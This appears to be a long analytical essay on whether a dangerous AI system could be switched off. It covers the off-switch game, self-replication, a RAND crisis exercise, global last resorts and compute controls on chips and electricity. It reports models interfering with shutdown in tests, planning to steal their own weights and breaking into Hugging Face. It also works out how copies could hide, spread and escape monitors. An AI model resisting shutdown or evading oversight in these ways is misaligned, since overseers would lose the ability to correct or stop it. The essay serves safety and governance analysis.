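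Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Can we just pull the plug?*, another part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, where they write that it is hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams. When companies caught models planning to steal their own weights, they found reasons to dismiss each case, such as the model being too incompetent to succeed. GPT-4o's return in August 2025, within days of its withdrawal, fits their point about revenue, since paying customers had demanded it.

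The record is mixed, however. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016, within a day of launching it, after users had taught it to post racist messages. OpenAI stopped its test runs in July 2026 and quarantined the weights of its main model. Those decisions cost little, because Tay earned nothing and the July model was not on sale. They suggest that companies will use an off-switch when the embarrassment is obvious and the cost is low. No company has yet had to decide whether to switch off its main source of income because of an uncertain warning.

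Regulators can influence a company's choice about whether to switch off a system if the company needs their permission to operate. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits 22 days later and accused the company of withholding part of the video, which Cruise denied. Within two days, Cruise had stopped its driverless cars nationwide, although the state had no technical means of halting them. Most AI models run without such a permit.

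Even a well-meaning company needs to know when to act. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach across companies' safety frameworks. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, tells Hall that the people in charge may have to decide before they have all the information. A factory worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a machine knows at once to hit the red button, but the signs of a rogue agent may be a few odd lines in a log that somebody has to interpret.

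One response is to automate the first decision. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI overhauled its response system after the July break-in, and that an AI "security guard" now monitors other models. OpenAI aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". This could cut the time to decide from days to seconds. But false alarms will interrupt legitimate work, and staff who tire of them may raise the threshold or turn the guard off. The procedure also covers only machines that OpenAI controls.

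Some experts dislike the word "switch" for this reason. Axios notes that a powerful AI system runs across many computers, so there is no single plug. In Hall's article, Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers an "ecosystem of actions" that can stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and says these are useless to a company that hasn't decided in advance how it will respond. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, calls the single switch "reductive". They are right about how the machinery works, as the ladder of six measures shows. But Vermeer's cable also exists, and the metaphor is accurate enough when one organisation owns the building, the machines and the model and wants to stop all three.

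### What else would stop

Switching off a system also switches off whatever depends on it. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than anyone is learning to manage the risks. The effects of a sudden stop were visible in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. Engineers had a fix within hours, but staff had to repair many of the machines one by one.

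Large shutdowns would also affect the grid. When 3,800 megawatts of demand suddenly disappeared in Virginia, the grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.092 hertz, and operators had to reduce generation quickly. They restored the balance in nine minutes, so the grid can survive losing several big data centres at once. An official who wanted to disconnect many more would be wise to warn the grid operators first and proceed in stages, which takes longer.

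The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) states the most hostile view of the AI Kill Switch Act in its title. A sensible worry behind such criticism is that if an official can stop a widely used model by remote command, a foreign government or a criminal could get hold of the command and use it too. The more hospitals and power companies rely on the model, the more damage a false order would do. A switch that someone has to operate in person, inside the building, is slower but much harder to steal.

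The lawful holder of an off-switch could misuse it too. In January 2011 the Egyptian government ordered the country's internet providers to shut down during mass protests, and most of Egypt was offline for five days. A year earlier, American critics had attacked a cybersecurity bill as an "internet kill switch" for the president, and Congress never passed it. A government with the power to switch off AI systems could use it against a company that had refused a contract, or whose chatbot gave unwelcome answers before an election.

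The usual protection against abuse is to make officials prove their case to a judge first, but this delays the decision. A law could instead allow an immediate shutdown for a day or two and require a judge's approval to extend it. That would limit how long a government could silence a company without good reason, but hospitals and other users would still lose the model immediately.

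## Switching off a system that resists or has spread

People can stop an AI system by opening a circuit breaker if they know which building it runs in, it doesn't interfere with the breaker, and it has no copies elsewhere. The people who worry most about AI are concerned about systems that interfere with their off-switch or already run in several places. Premise 4, that people can stop a dangerous system in time, has to hold for those systems too.

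### Why a system might have a stake in staying on

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep thinking machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines how hard that would be. It credits Omohundro with the argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist being switched off. As Stuart Russell, a co-author, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." This is the usual reply to people who argued that a machine would have no reason to resist unless somebody programmed it with a drive to survive.

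Take the agent that has to get flowers to Lisbon. Before it has placed the order:

chance of flowers if it keeps running > chance of flowers if someone stops it

If the agent picks whichever action makes the flowers most likely, it will prefer an action that keeps it running to one that lets people stop it, even if it has no fear of death or any other feeling.

The argument applies only if the system plans ahead, recognises that someone might stop it, and has some means of interfering. Its goal must also be unfinished. Once the florist has accepted the order, the system no longer has a reason to resist being switched off, but an agent that manages a company's purchasing for years always has unfinished work.

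In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. *If AI attempts to take over world* (Williams, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude did this. Anthropic was trying to provoke misbehaviour, so the tests are weak evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary use.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a design that would remove the incentive. In their game, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. U is positive if the action would help her and negative if it would harm her. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for her, but it isn't sure what U is. It has three options:

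- Act at once, bypassing her, for a result of U.
- Switch itself off, for a result of 0.
- Tell her what it plans and wait. She then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

If she knows her own interests, she lets the robot act only when U is positive. Waiting therefore gives U when the action is good and 0 when it is bad. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is:

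gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

E stands for the average over everything the robot thinks possible, weighted by probability. Suppose the robot gives a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −20:

acting at once = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

switching itself off = 0

asking = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The gain is 6, so the robot does best by letting her control the off-switch. Her choice gives it information it lacks, and free information can't make a rational decision worse on average.

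In this example there was little risk of the robot disabling the switch, because a robot that couldn't ask would turn itself off rather than act. The risk grows with the robot's confidence. The next table keeps the same payoffs and changes the probability. Its last column gives the error rate at which asking the person stops being worthwhile, assuming she makes the wrong choice equally often for good and bad actions.

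| Chance the action is good | Acting at once | Asking | Gain | Error rate that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A robot that is 99% sure its action is right will leave its off-switch working if the person overseeing it is wrong one time in a hundred, but not if the person is wrong one time in thirty. A robot that is completely sure gains nothing by asking, and any human error gives it a reason to disable the switch. Sometimes people would want the switch disabled. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has reliable information about what it should do, which the toddler lacks, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off-switch.

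Later work has generalized the result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that, for any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the person's preferences as messages to the robot.

The obvious recommendation is to build machines that are unsure what people want, but a machine with too much doubt is useless because it can't tell which action is worth proposing. The loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. The original game also assumes that the robot can get information only from the person. A robot with other sources might disable the switch and consult them before deciding what to do.

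A bigger difficulty is that the robot in the game already has the right aim. A system with some other goal learns nothing about that goal from a person's decision to switch it off, so it never does better by leaving itself open to being switched off. Nobody writes U into a language model, either. Training shapes what the model does, and engineers can't yet inspect it to find out how sure it is about what people want. One of the agents that attacked Hugging Face expressed doubt and carried on, so doubt does not by itself make a system stop and ask.

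### Systems that are hard to stop anyway

Many things are hard to stop even though they have no goals. Six properties cause this, and a system with enough of any one of them can be very hard to switch off.

| Property | Effect on a shutdown | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The damage is done before anyone can react | Knight Capital's faulty trading software |
| Concealment | Nobody sees a reason to act | A slow leak in a gas main |
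| Redundancy | Stopping one part leaves the rest running | A website that runs from several data centres |
| Dependence | Stopping it hurts people, who object | A bank that is too big to fail |
| Defence | It can retaliate, or others protect it | A company with good lawyers |
| Growth | It spreads faster than people can remove it | A computer worm |

Companies build some of these properties into their products on purpose. Customers pay for a service that keeps running when a server breaks, and a product they can't do without is profitable. Their dependence can also be emotional, as the campaign to bring back GPT-4o showed. An AI system could therefore become hard to switch off through ordinary business decisions, long before it had any plan to resist. The other properties are more likely to come from mistakes, malice or a capable system's own planning.

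Growth is the hardest of the six to reverse. Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, infected millions of Windows computers even though Microsoft had already released a fix. An international group of companies and researchers blocked the web addresses it used to receive instructions, but ten years later it was still on hundreds of thousands of machines. However, Conficker was a tiny program that could run on any office computer, and a leading AI model is far too large to do that.

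### The race against a second copy

When a system can copy itself, people have to meet an earlier deadline than the first serious harm:

time to detect + time to decide + time to carry out the decision < time to restart elsewhere

Switching off the original system leaves any undetected copy in place. Colgan and colleagues analyse power cuts only for agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves, and they warn that some agents seem able to move to almost any device.

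How hard it is to switch off a system that has spread depends partly on what has moved. An agent is often a small program that sends requests to a model running elsewhere. The program can run on a cheap laptop, but it does nothing useful once the company that holds the weights refuses its requests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a system as having replicated itself only if it has set up its weights, its application code and the software environment they need on other machines, without human supervision. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that researchers were especially alarmed that summer by AI agents getting onto the internet and, in at least one case, coordinating there. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had not replicated in the full sense, because they still depended on OpenAI's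 machines.

Companies have begun to shorten the time it takes to detect and stop a misbehaving AI. When OpenAI's AI monitor raises an alarm, staff now have to pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, Axios reports. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But the 30-minute rule only helps if the monitor raises an alarm. Anthropic tested monitors on 40 simulated attacks, running each attack ten times. The monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. Anthropic had designed the attacks specially, so these figures do not show how often monitors catch everyday misbehaviour.

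On the right-hand side, the first delay is moving the weights:

transfer time = file size ÷ connection speed

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is 8,000 gigabits and takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit a second. A model with 30 billion weights takes four minutes. Staff who got an alarm at the start and acted within half an hour could interrupt the first transfer but not the second. A company can lengthen both transfers by limiting how much data leaves its servers, and Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025. RAND also urges governments to strengthen the security around weights. Interrupting a transfer would not contain a model whose weights are already public, such as Meta's Llama 3, because anyone may already have a copy.

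### The hardware a copy needs

To run at a useful speed, a copy needs enough fast memory to hold its weights:

memory = number of weights × bytes per weight

Engineers can store each weight less precisely to save space, at some cost in quality.

| Model | 2 bytes per weight | 1 byte | Half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |
| 30 billion weights | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |

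At one byte per weight, the larger model needs six AI chips with about 190 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights. It also needs memory for the text it is processing, so in practice it needs a server with eight chips. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars and draws more than ten kilowatts, several times what a household socket can supply. An ordinary server with enough memory can also run a model of this size, but far more slowly. The smaller model, at half a byte per weight, fits on a good gaming graphics card.

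So a large model could hide on only a limited number of machines, while a small one could hide almost anywhere. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It* that a superhuman AI might overcome this limit by working out how to run much smaller copies of itself on stolen computers, or by finding refuge in a rogue state's data centre. The second route needs only a willing government. The first is harder, because training a small model to imitate a large one takes time and a good deal of compute, and the copy is usually less capable than the original. That becomes less reassuring as small models improve, though, and today's outperform the largest models of 2023 at many tasks.

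### How long a copy could stay hidden

The sceptical case is strongest for large copies. A few companies own most of the suitable chips, and somebody pays for every hour a chip runs. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, one copy on eight chips costs:

8 × $3 × 24 ≈ $580 a day

That is more than $200,000 a year, which the copy would have to earn or steal. Criminals already steal computing time to produce cryptocurrency, and the victims often find out from the bill. But a bill may take a month to arrive, and a copy that pays for its own computing might not look suspicious.

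Whether a population of copies grows or dies out depends on the same ratio as in an epidemic:

new copies per copy = time before someone finds it ÷ time it needs to set up another

Suppose 1,000 copies are at large, each needs 20 days to acquire another server, and investigators find a copy after ten days on average. Each copy then leaves half a successor on average, so the number halves every round and about one copy is left after ten rounds. If investigators take 40 days, the number doubles every round. Investigators can therefore take some time to find each copy, as long as they find copies faster than the copies multiply. They would also get better at finding copies once they knew what to look for, and chip owners would guard their machines more carefully.

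Shutting down the last copy could still be very difficult. If the world had ten million suitable chips, an AI secretly using one in a thousand could run 1,250 copies. That is comparable to the staff of a medium-sized company, and far fewer than Karnofsky's several hundred million. A group that size could do serious damage, but it would be poorly placed to fight a civilisation that was looking for it.

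This reasoning assumes that someone would notice unexplained use of chips. Inside an AI company they may not, because thousands of experiments run there at any time. The weights are also already on site, so a copy that started there would not need to transfer anything over the internet or rent a server. METR calls this danger "rogue deployment". Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took the risk seriously enough to take part in a pilot assessment of it, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

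### An exercise at RAND

Even a visible attack may leave officials unsure what to switch off. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times from the spring of 2025, with 50 participants in all. The participants, 17 current or former US government officials and 33 analysts, played the president's senior security advisers in a two-hour crisis meeting.

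In the first half, a cyberattack had hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread worldwide and were taking over factories, and they did not communicate.

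The players' choices depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. They could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its cooperation at the same time. A few measures made sense in every case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

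Many players also found they had no off-switch for the machines under attack. They didn't know which robots and control systems were in use across the country, which were most vulnerable, or whether anyone could shut down some without shutting down all. Foreign companies had made many of the robots. Some players wanted physical switches built into such machines, since an attacker might control the software, but others worried that giving the government the power to turn off so many products could threaten security and civil rights.

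RAND wrote the agents' spread into the script, so the exercise is no evidence that agents could spread so far. Many players said an effective response might be nearly impossible, but they were partly reacting to that script. The exercise is better evidence about the timing of decisions. Smith and colleagues let a week of game time pass before the players learned who was responsible. This seems realistic, since OpenAI needed at least that long to connect its own agents to the Hugging Face attack.

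### Three last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), the RAND researcher who led the extinction study, examines what the United States could do if it lost this race completely. He assumes an AI that is spreading around the world, threatens human survival or the US government, and can run without human maintenance. He considers only measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States might take alone and at short notice. He leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, although he thinks they would probably be essential.

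The most violent is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse that produces high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. A strong pulse would cover roughly 100,000 square kilometres, about the area of Iceland. To cover a tenth of the world's land:

15,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions

Nobody can say how many computers this would disable. An American nuclear test over the Pacific in 1962 put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, but electronics have changed too much since then for the test to be a good guide. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the pulse to about a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may have similar protection. Power lines are more exposed, so the attack might stop the AI by cutting off everyone's electricity. If the AI then recovered from backups,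 people would have to fight it without a working grid. The attack would look like the start of a nuclear war to other nuclear powers, and they might respond in kind. Vermeer doubts that all the conditions for success could be met at once, and points out that if the targets were known, it would be better to cut their power.

Shutting down the internet would not kill an AI, but it might stop it from spreading and keep its copies from coordinating. Egypt's government could order a national shutdown in 2011, but nobody can give such an order to the whole world. Vermeer examines three ways of trying:

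- The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes that data follows. The US government would have to control nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- The operators of the internet's central address directory could close it. Nine of the twelve operators have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so this is the most practical of the three. But other computers keep copies of the directory, and most look-ups would go on working for about a day. The directory mainly turns names that people can remember into numbers, and an AI could use the numbers.
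- Crews could disconnect the cables. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private links would carry some of the rest.

All three would also cut people off from payments, emergency services and one another. People would then have to find and delete every copy of the AI without using the internet to organise the search.

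Vermeer thinks a third option, using other AI programs against the rogue one, is more likely to work than the first two, but no such program exists yet. One version, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing capacity the rogue AI needed. The Morris worm did much the same by accident. The other version would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. A worm called Welchia did something similar in 2003. It removed the harmful Blaster worm from the computers it reached and installed Microsoft's fix, but it produced so much traffic that it disrupted Air Canada's check-in system and a US Navy network.

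A program that hunts a capable AI would need abilities close to those of its target, and people would have to keep control of it. Vermeer suspects that these two requirements may be incompatible, since restrictions that keep the hunter obedient could also make it lose. The hunter's best chance of making up for the restrictions is better access to hardware. It could have whole data centres to itself, while the rogue AI would have to gather computing power from machines whose owners were trying to remove it.

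## Chips, data centres and electricity as control points

A rogue AI that has to scavenge for computing power is weaker if people have already decided who can have it. Disconnecting racks, cutting cables and releasing hunter programs are all responses to something going wrong. Governments and companies can also act earlier, at a control point, which is a part of the physical supply or network that a system needs and someone else can withhold. Chips, data centres and electricity are the obvious ones. If officials denied them to a dangerous project before it produced anything, premise 4 would depend less on somebody reacting within hours.

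### Four properties of compute

The standard case for starting with the chips comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. People can copy data and algorithms easily, and trained models too, but nobody can download a chip. Sastry and colleagues credit compute with four properties:

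- It is detectable, because a large AI project needs thousands of chips, with power and cooling to match.
- It is excludable, because a chip is an object that its seller or owner can keep from someone.
- It is quantifiable, because people can count chips and measure how fast each one works.
- Its supply is concentrated in a few companies.

In 2024 Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at more than 90%. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* also counts the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves. It converts all the chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do as many calculations per second.

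| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped, last quarter of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

Manufacturing is more concentrated than design. Every company in the table except Huawei relies on TSMC in Taiwan to make its best chips, and TSMC prints them with machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype of one, so ASML's monopoly may not last, although the team had not yet made working chips with it.

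Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest. The owners could therefore withhold it. The same estimates imply that the five leading developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, out of a world total of about 16 million. Rules that covered only those five developers would therefore miss most of the chips.

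The largest AI data centres are hard to hide, partly because they need massive chillers (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres through satellite pictures, building permits and other records. The biggest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1,246 megawatts of power for its computers and computing power equivalent to 1.475 million H100s. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests using satellite pictures to help verify future agreements on AI.

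They would not be enough by themselves. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and that sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the sites it tracked held an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September, which leaves more than half unmapped. Pictures of a data centre's roof also don't show whether the chips inside are being used to train a new model or to serve customers.

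Chips are easy to count, but it is harder to tell how much AI work they can do. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew only 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work by the end of the year, so an unchanged legal limit on calculations per second would have allowed that much more agent work.

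How easily AI compute can be withheld depends on who is withholding it and from whom. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The US government can therefore keep compute from others far more easily than the UK government can.

All four properties apply better to training a model than to running it, because a single copy needs so few chips to run. Control over chips can therefore have a large effect on who builds a powerful model, but much less on who runs one that already exists.

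### Export licences

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence for selling the most powerful AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, grades chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly:

TPP = trillions of calculations per second × bits in each number

An H100 does about 1,980 trillion calculations a second on eight-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800.

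The United States both loosened and tightened its controls on chip exports in 2026. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell the Nvidia H200 and similar chips to China by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The conditions for sellers include showing that the combined total processing performance (TPP) of the chips they want to export is at most half that of the chips shipped to American customers, and listing any intended users in certain countries who would access the chips over the internet (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). In May, BIS clarified that the licence requirement also applies to Chinese-owned companies' offices outside China, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

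The rule that took effect on 19 November deals with renting chips. A company that can't buy them may still be able to use them remotely in a third country, and BIS (2026) wants to stop this from undermining its limits on sales. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one. Sites that already provide that much have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers will divert chips.

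In H100s, the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This is about one two-thousandth of Colossus 2. Meta used about 31 million chip-hours to train its largest Llama 3 model, which would take 760 chips more than four and a half years. But at 16 chips per copy, the same 760 chips could run about 47 copies of a trained model with a trillion weights. A threshold that rules out training a leading model can therefore still allow dozens of copies of a finished model to work at once.

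The export rules aim to hold back rival countries, and running a dangerous agent on rented machines in Virginia requires no export licence. The rules may still help indirectly, because they push data-centre operators to find out who their customers are and how much compute each one uses. In Colgan and colleagues' example of a rogue agent in a leased building, good records of this would help investigators trace the machines.

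The November rule also removed an export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. The government kept its controls on hardware, which is much harder to smuggle than model weights.

### Reporting large training runs

A government can also require companies to report large training runs. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told developers to report any run above 10²⁶ calculations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. Developers must notify the European Commission if a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, and the law presumes that such a model poses systemic risks.

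The usual rule of thumb, six calculations per weight per token, shows what these numbers mean. For a model with a trillion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × 10¹² × 15 × 10¹² = 9 × 10²⁵

That falls just short of the old American line but is nine times the European one.

Sastry and colleagues propose that cloud companies report large runs too, since a developer that wants to break the rules may not report itself. A customer could try to avoid this by splitting a run among several providers. They also propose an international register of AI chips, which would make splitting easier to notice because officials could compare what each provider declares with the chips it owns. They suggest ways for a provider to check what kind of work its machines are doing without reading the customer's data. None of these measures would reveal a stolen model running on 16 chips, because every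 reporting threshold is far higher than that.

### Chips that need permission to run

Reporting tells officials about a run but does not stop it. In January 2024 Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed putting the means of enforcement inside the chip. A version of the idea that needs no internet connection works like this:

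1. The factory builds a small security module into each chip, with a secret key that identifies that chip.
2. An issuer, which could be a regulator or the manufacturer, writes a licence that names the chip and allows it a certain amount of work. The issuer signs the licence with a digital key of its own.
3. The owner gives the licence to the chip, if necessary from a memory stick, and the module checks the signature. A forged licence fails.
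4. A counter in the module runs down as the chip works.
5. When the counter reaches zero, the chip stops, or slows down drastically, until it receives another licence.

This reverses the usual situation in an emergency. Normally a system runs until somebody reaches it and cuts it off. With expiring licences it stops unless somebody renews its permission, so the issuer doesn't have to get past a locked door or a hostile owner. The wait has a known limit:

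time until the chip stops ≤ time left on its licence

With 30-day licences and evenly spread renewals, a chip would run for another 15 days on average after the issuer decided to refuse it. Monthly licences are therefore far too slow to stop an attack already in progress, which may take only hours. Daily licences would be faster, but a failure at the issuer lasting more than a day would stop every licensed chip in the world, including those hospitals use.

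The issuer must also know which chips to refuse. If a copy is hiding on unknown machines, the issuer can either refuse everyone or require owners to account for what their chips are doing before it renews their licences. The second option would probably expose many hidden copies, but it would also subject every legitimate user to regular inspections.

In 2024, RAND researchers suggested a variation in which each chip could exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of others, enough to run a model but not to train a large one. The same year, the researcher James Petrie proposed adding licences to existing types of chip by changing their firmware, the basic software built into them. That would be quicker than waiting for new hardware, though probably easier to defeat.

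Other proposals check only where a chip is. A trusted server sends it a question, and the chip returns a signed answer. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so:

distance ≤ 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An answer from Beijing would take at least 45 milliseconds. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some form of location check. Nvidia built optional location-checking software later that year.

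New chips would soon outnumber those without any module, because the industry is growing so fast. Quarterly additions of AI compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report. If that continued and no chip wore out, the share of all compute less than T years old would be:

1 − 2.5⁻ᵀ

That comes to 60% after one year, 84% after two and 94% after three. But a copy trying to avoid the licences would run on the older chips, which would take years to fail. The right to use them would presumably become more valuable in the meantime.

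### Reading the electricity meter

A power company learns about a large data centre long before it opens, because connecting it takes planning. Regulators could require utilities to report these customers, and could compare each site's demand with the chips its owner has declared. A 2025 Texas law, intended to prevent blackouts, already requires very large customers that connect from 2026 onwards to have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them in a grid emergency.

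Colossus 2 gives an idea of what a meter could detect:

1,246 MW ÷ 1,475,000 ≈ 0.84 kW per H100-equivalent

At that efficiency, a 100-megawatt site would hold about 118,000 H100-equivalents and would be easy to spot. The 760 chips in the November rule would draw about 0.64 megawatts, as much as about 500 American homes. An inspector who saw only the electricity bill could mistake the site for a small factory. Energy monitoring is therefore a good way to find sites that could train a leading model, but it could easily miss smaller sites that could still run one.

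An inspector might also use a meter to tell training from serving, because training makes power demand swing more sharply. But operators already smooth out these swings, which would also disguise a training run.

Some sites generate their own electricity, which a utility can't cut off. TechSpot reports that Colossus 2 started up on natural gas turbines that xAI had installed across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. The project was still visible from outside, and Epoch AI's researchers identified the turbines in public satellite pictures.

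### What gets past the controls

Smuggling has long weakened export rules. CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all as fast as an H100, they would have less than a tenth of Colossus 2's computing capacity, so smuggling on this scale would not have closed the gap between China and the United States. Chinese chip factories have not closed it either. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. A hidden AI would need far less computing capacity than a country does. At 16 chips per copy, 140,000 chips could run 8,750 copies of a trillion-weight model.

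Better algorithms slowly undermine any fixed limit on compute. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months:

compute needed = original amount × ½^(months ÷ 8)

On that trend, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take about an eighth as many in two years. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would subject more ordinary companies to the rules. The largest developers benefit from the same savings, so control over compute may continue to determine who has the most capable models, even as everyone else becomes able to train better ones.

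Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the most serious gap for premise 4. In tests that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 compromised six recent versions of Firefox without human help, for about $1,000 each, but did not do the same to Google's Chrome. This model has already been trained, and export offices cannot recall the file.

Training could also be spread over many sites, each too small to attract attention. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on up to 112 H100s at a time, on three continents. By the rule of thumb, the run took about 6 × 10²² calculations, less than a thousandth of the old American reporting threshold. Training a leading model this way would be much harder, because the sites have to keep exchanging their results, and it would still take a very large number of chips. The big companies link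 data centres for training, but those data centres are highly conspicuous. The November rule's provision on linked sites addresses this kind of arrangement when the customer is Chinese.

### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia opposes building an off-switch into its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He compared the idea to the Clipper chip of 1993, which the US government hoped would protect phone calls while it kept decryption keys for the police. A researcher found a flaw in the chip the following year, and the government eventually abandoned it. Reber argues that deliberately building a weakness into every chip would help hackers and hostile states, because anyone who found it could exploit it in all of them.

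Nvidia has a commercial interest in this. A week earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chips it sold there. Foreign customers who suspect that the US government can turn off their computers have a reason to buy from Huawei instead. If they switch, that matters for safety as well as for Nvidia's profits, because a lock on American chips has no effect on another supplier's chips.

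Expiring licences answer part of the objection, because a chip that only counts down has no stop command for a hacker to send. But someone who disabled the issuer could still stop the world's licensed chips once their licences ran out, and someone who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences, including to a rogue system. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of 22 organisations. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary, whose department runs the export controls.

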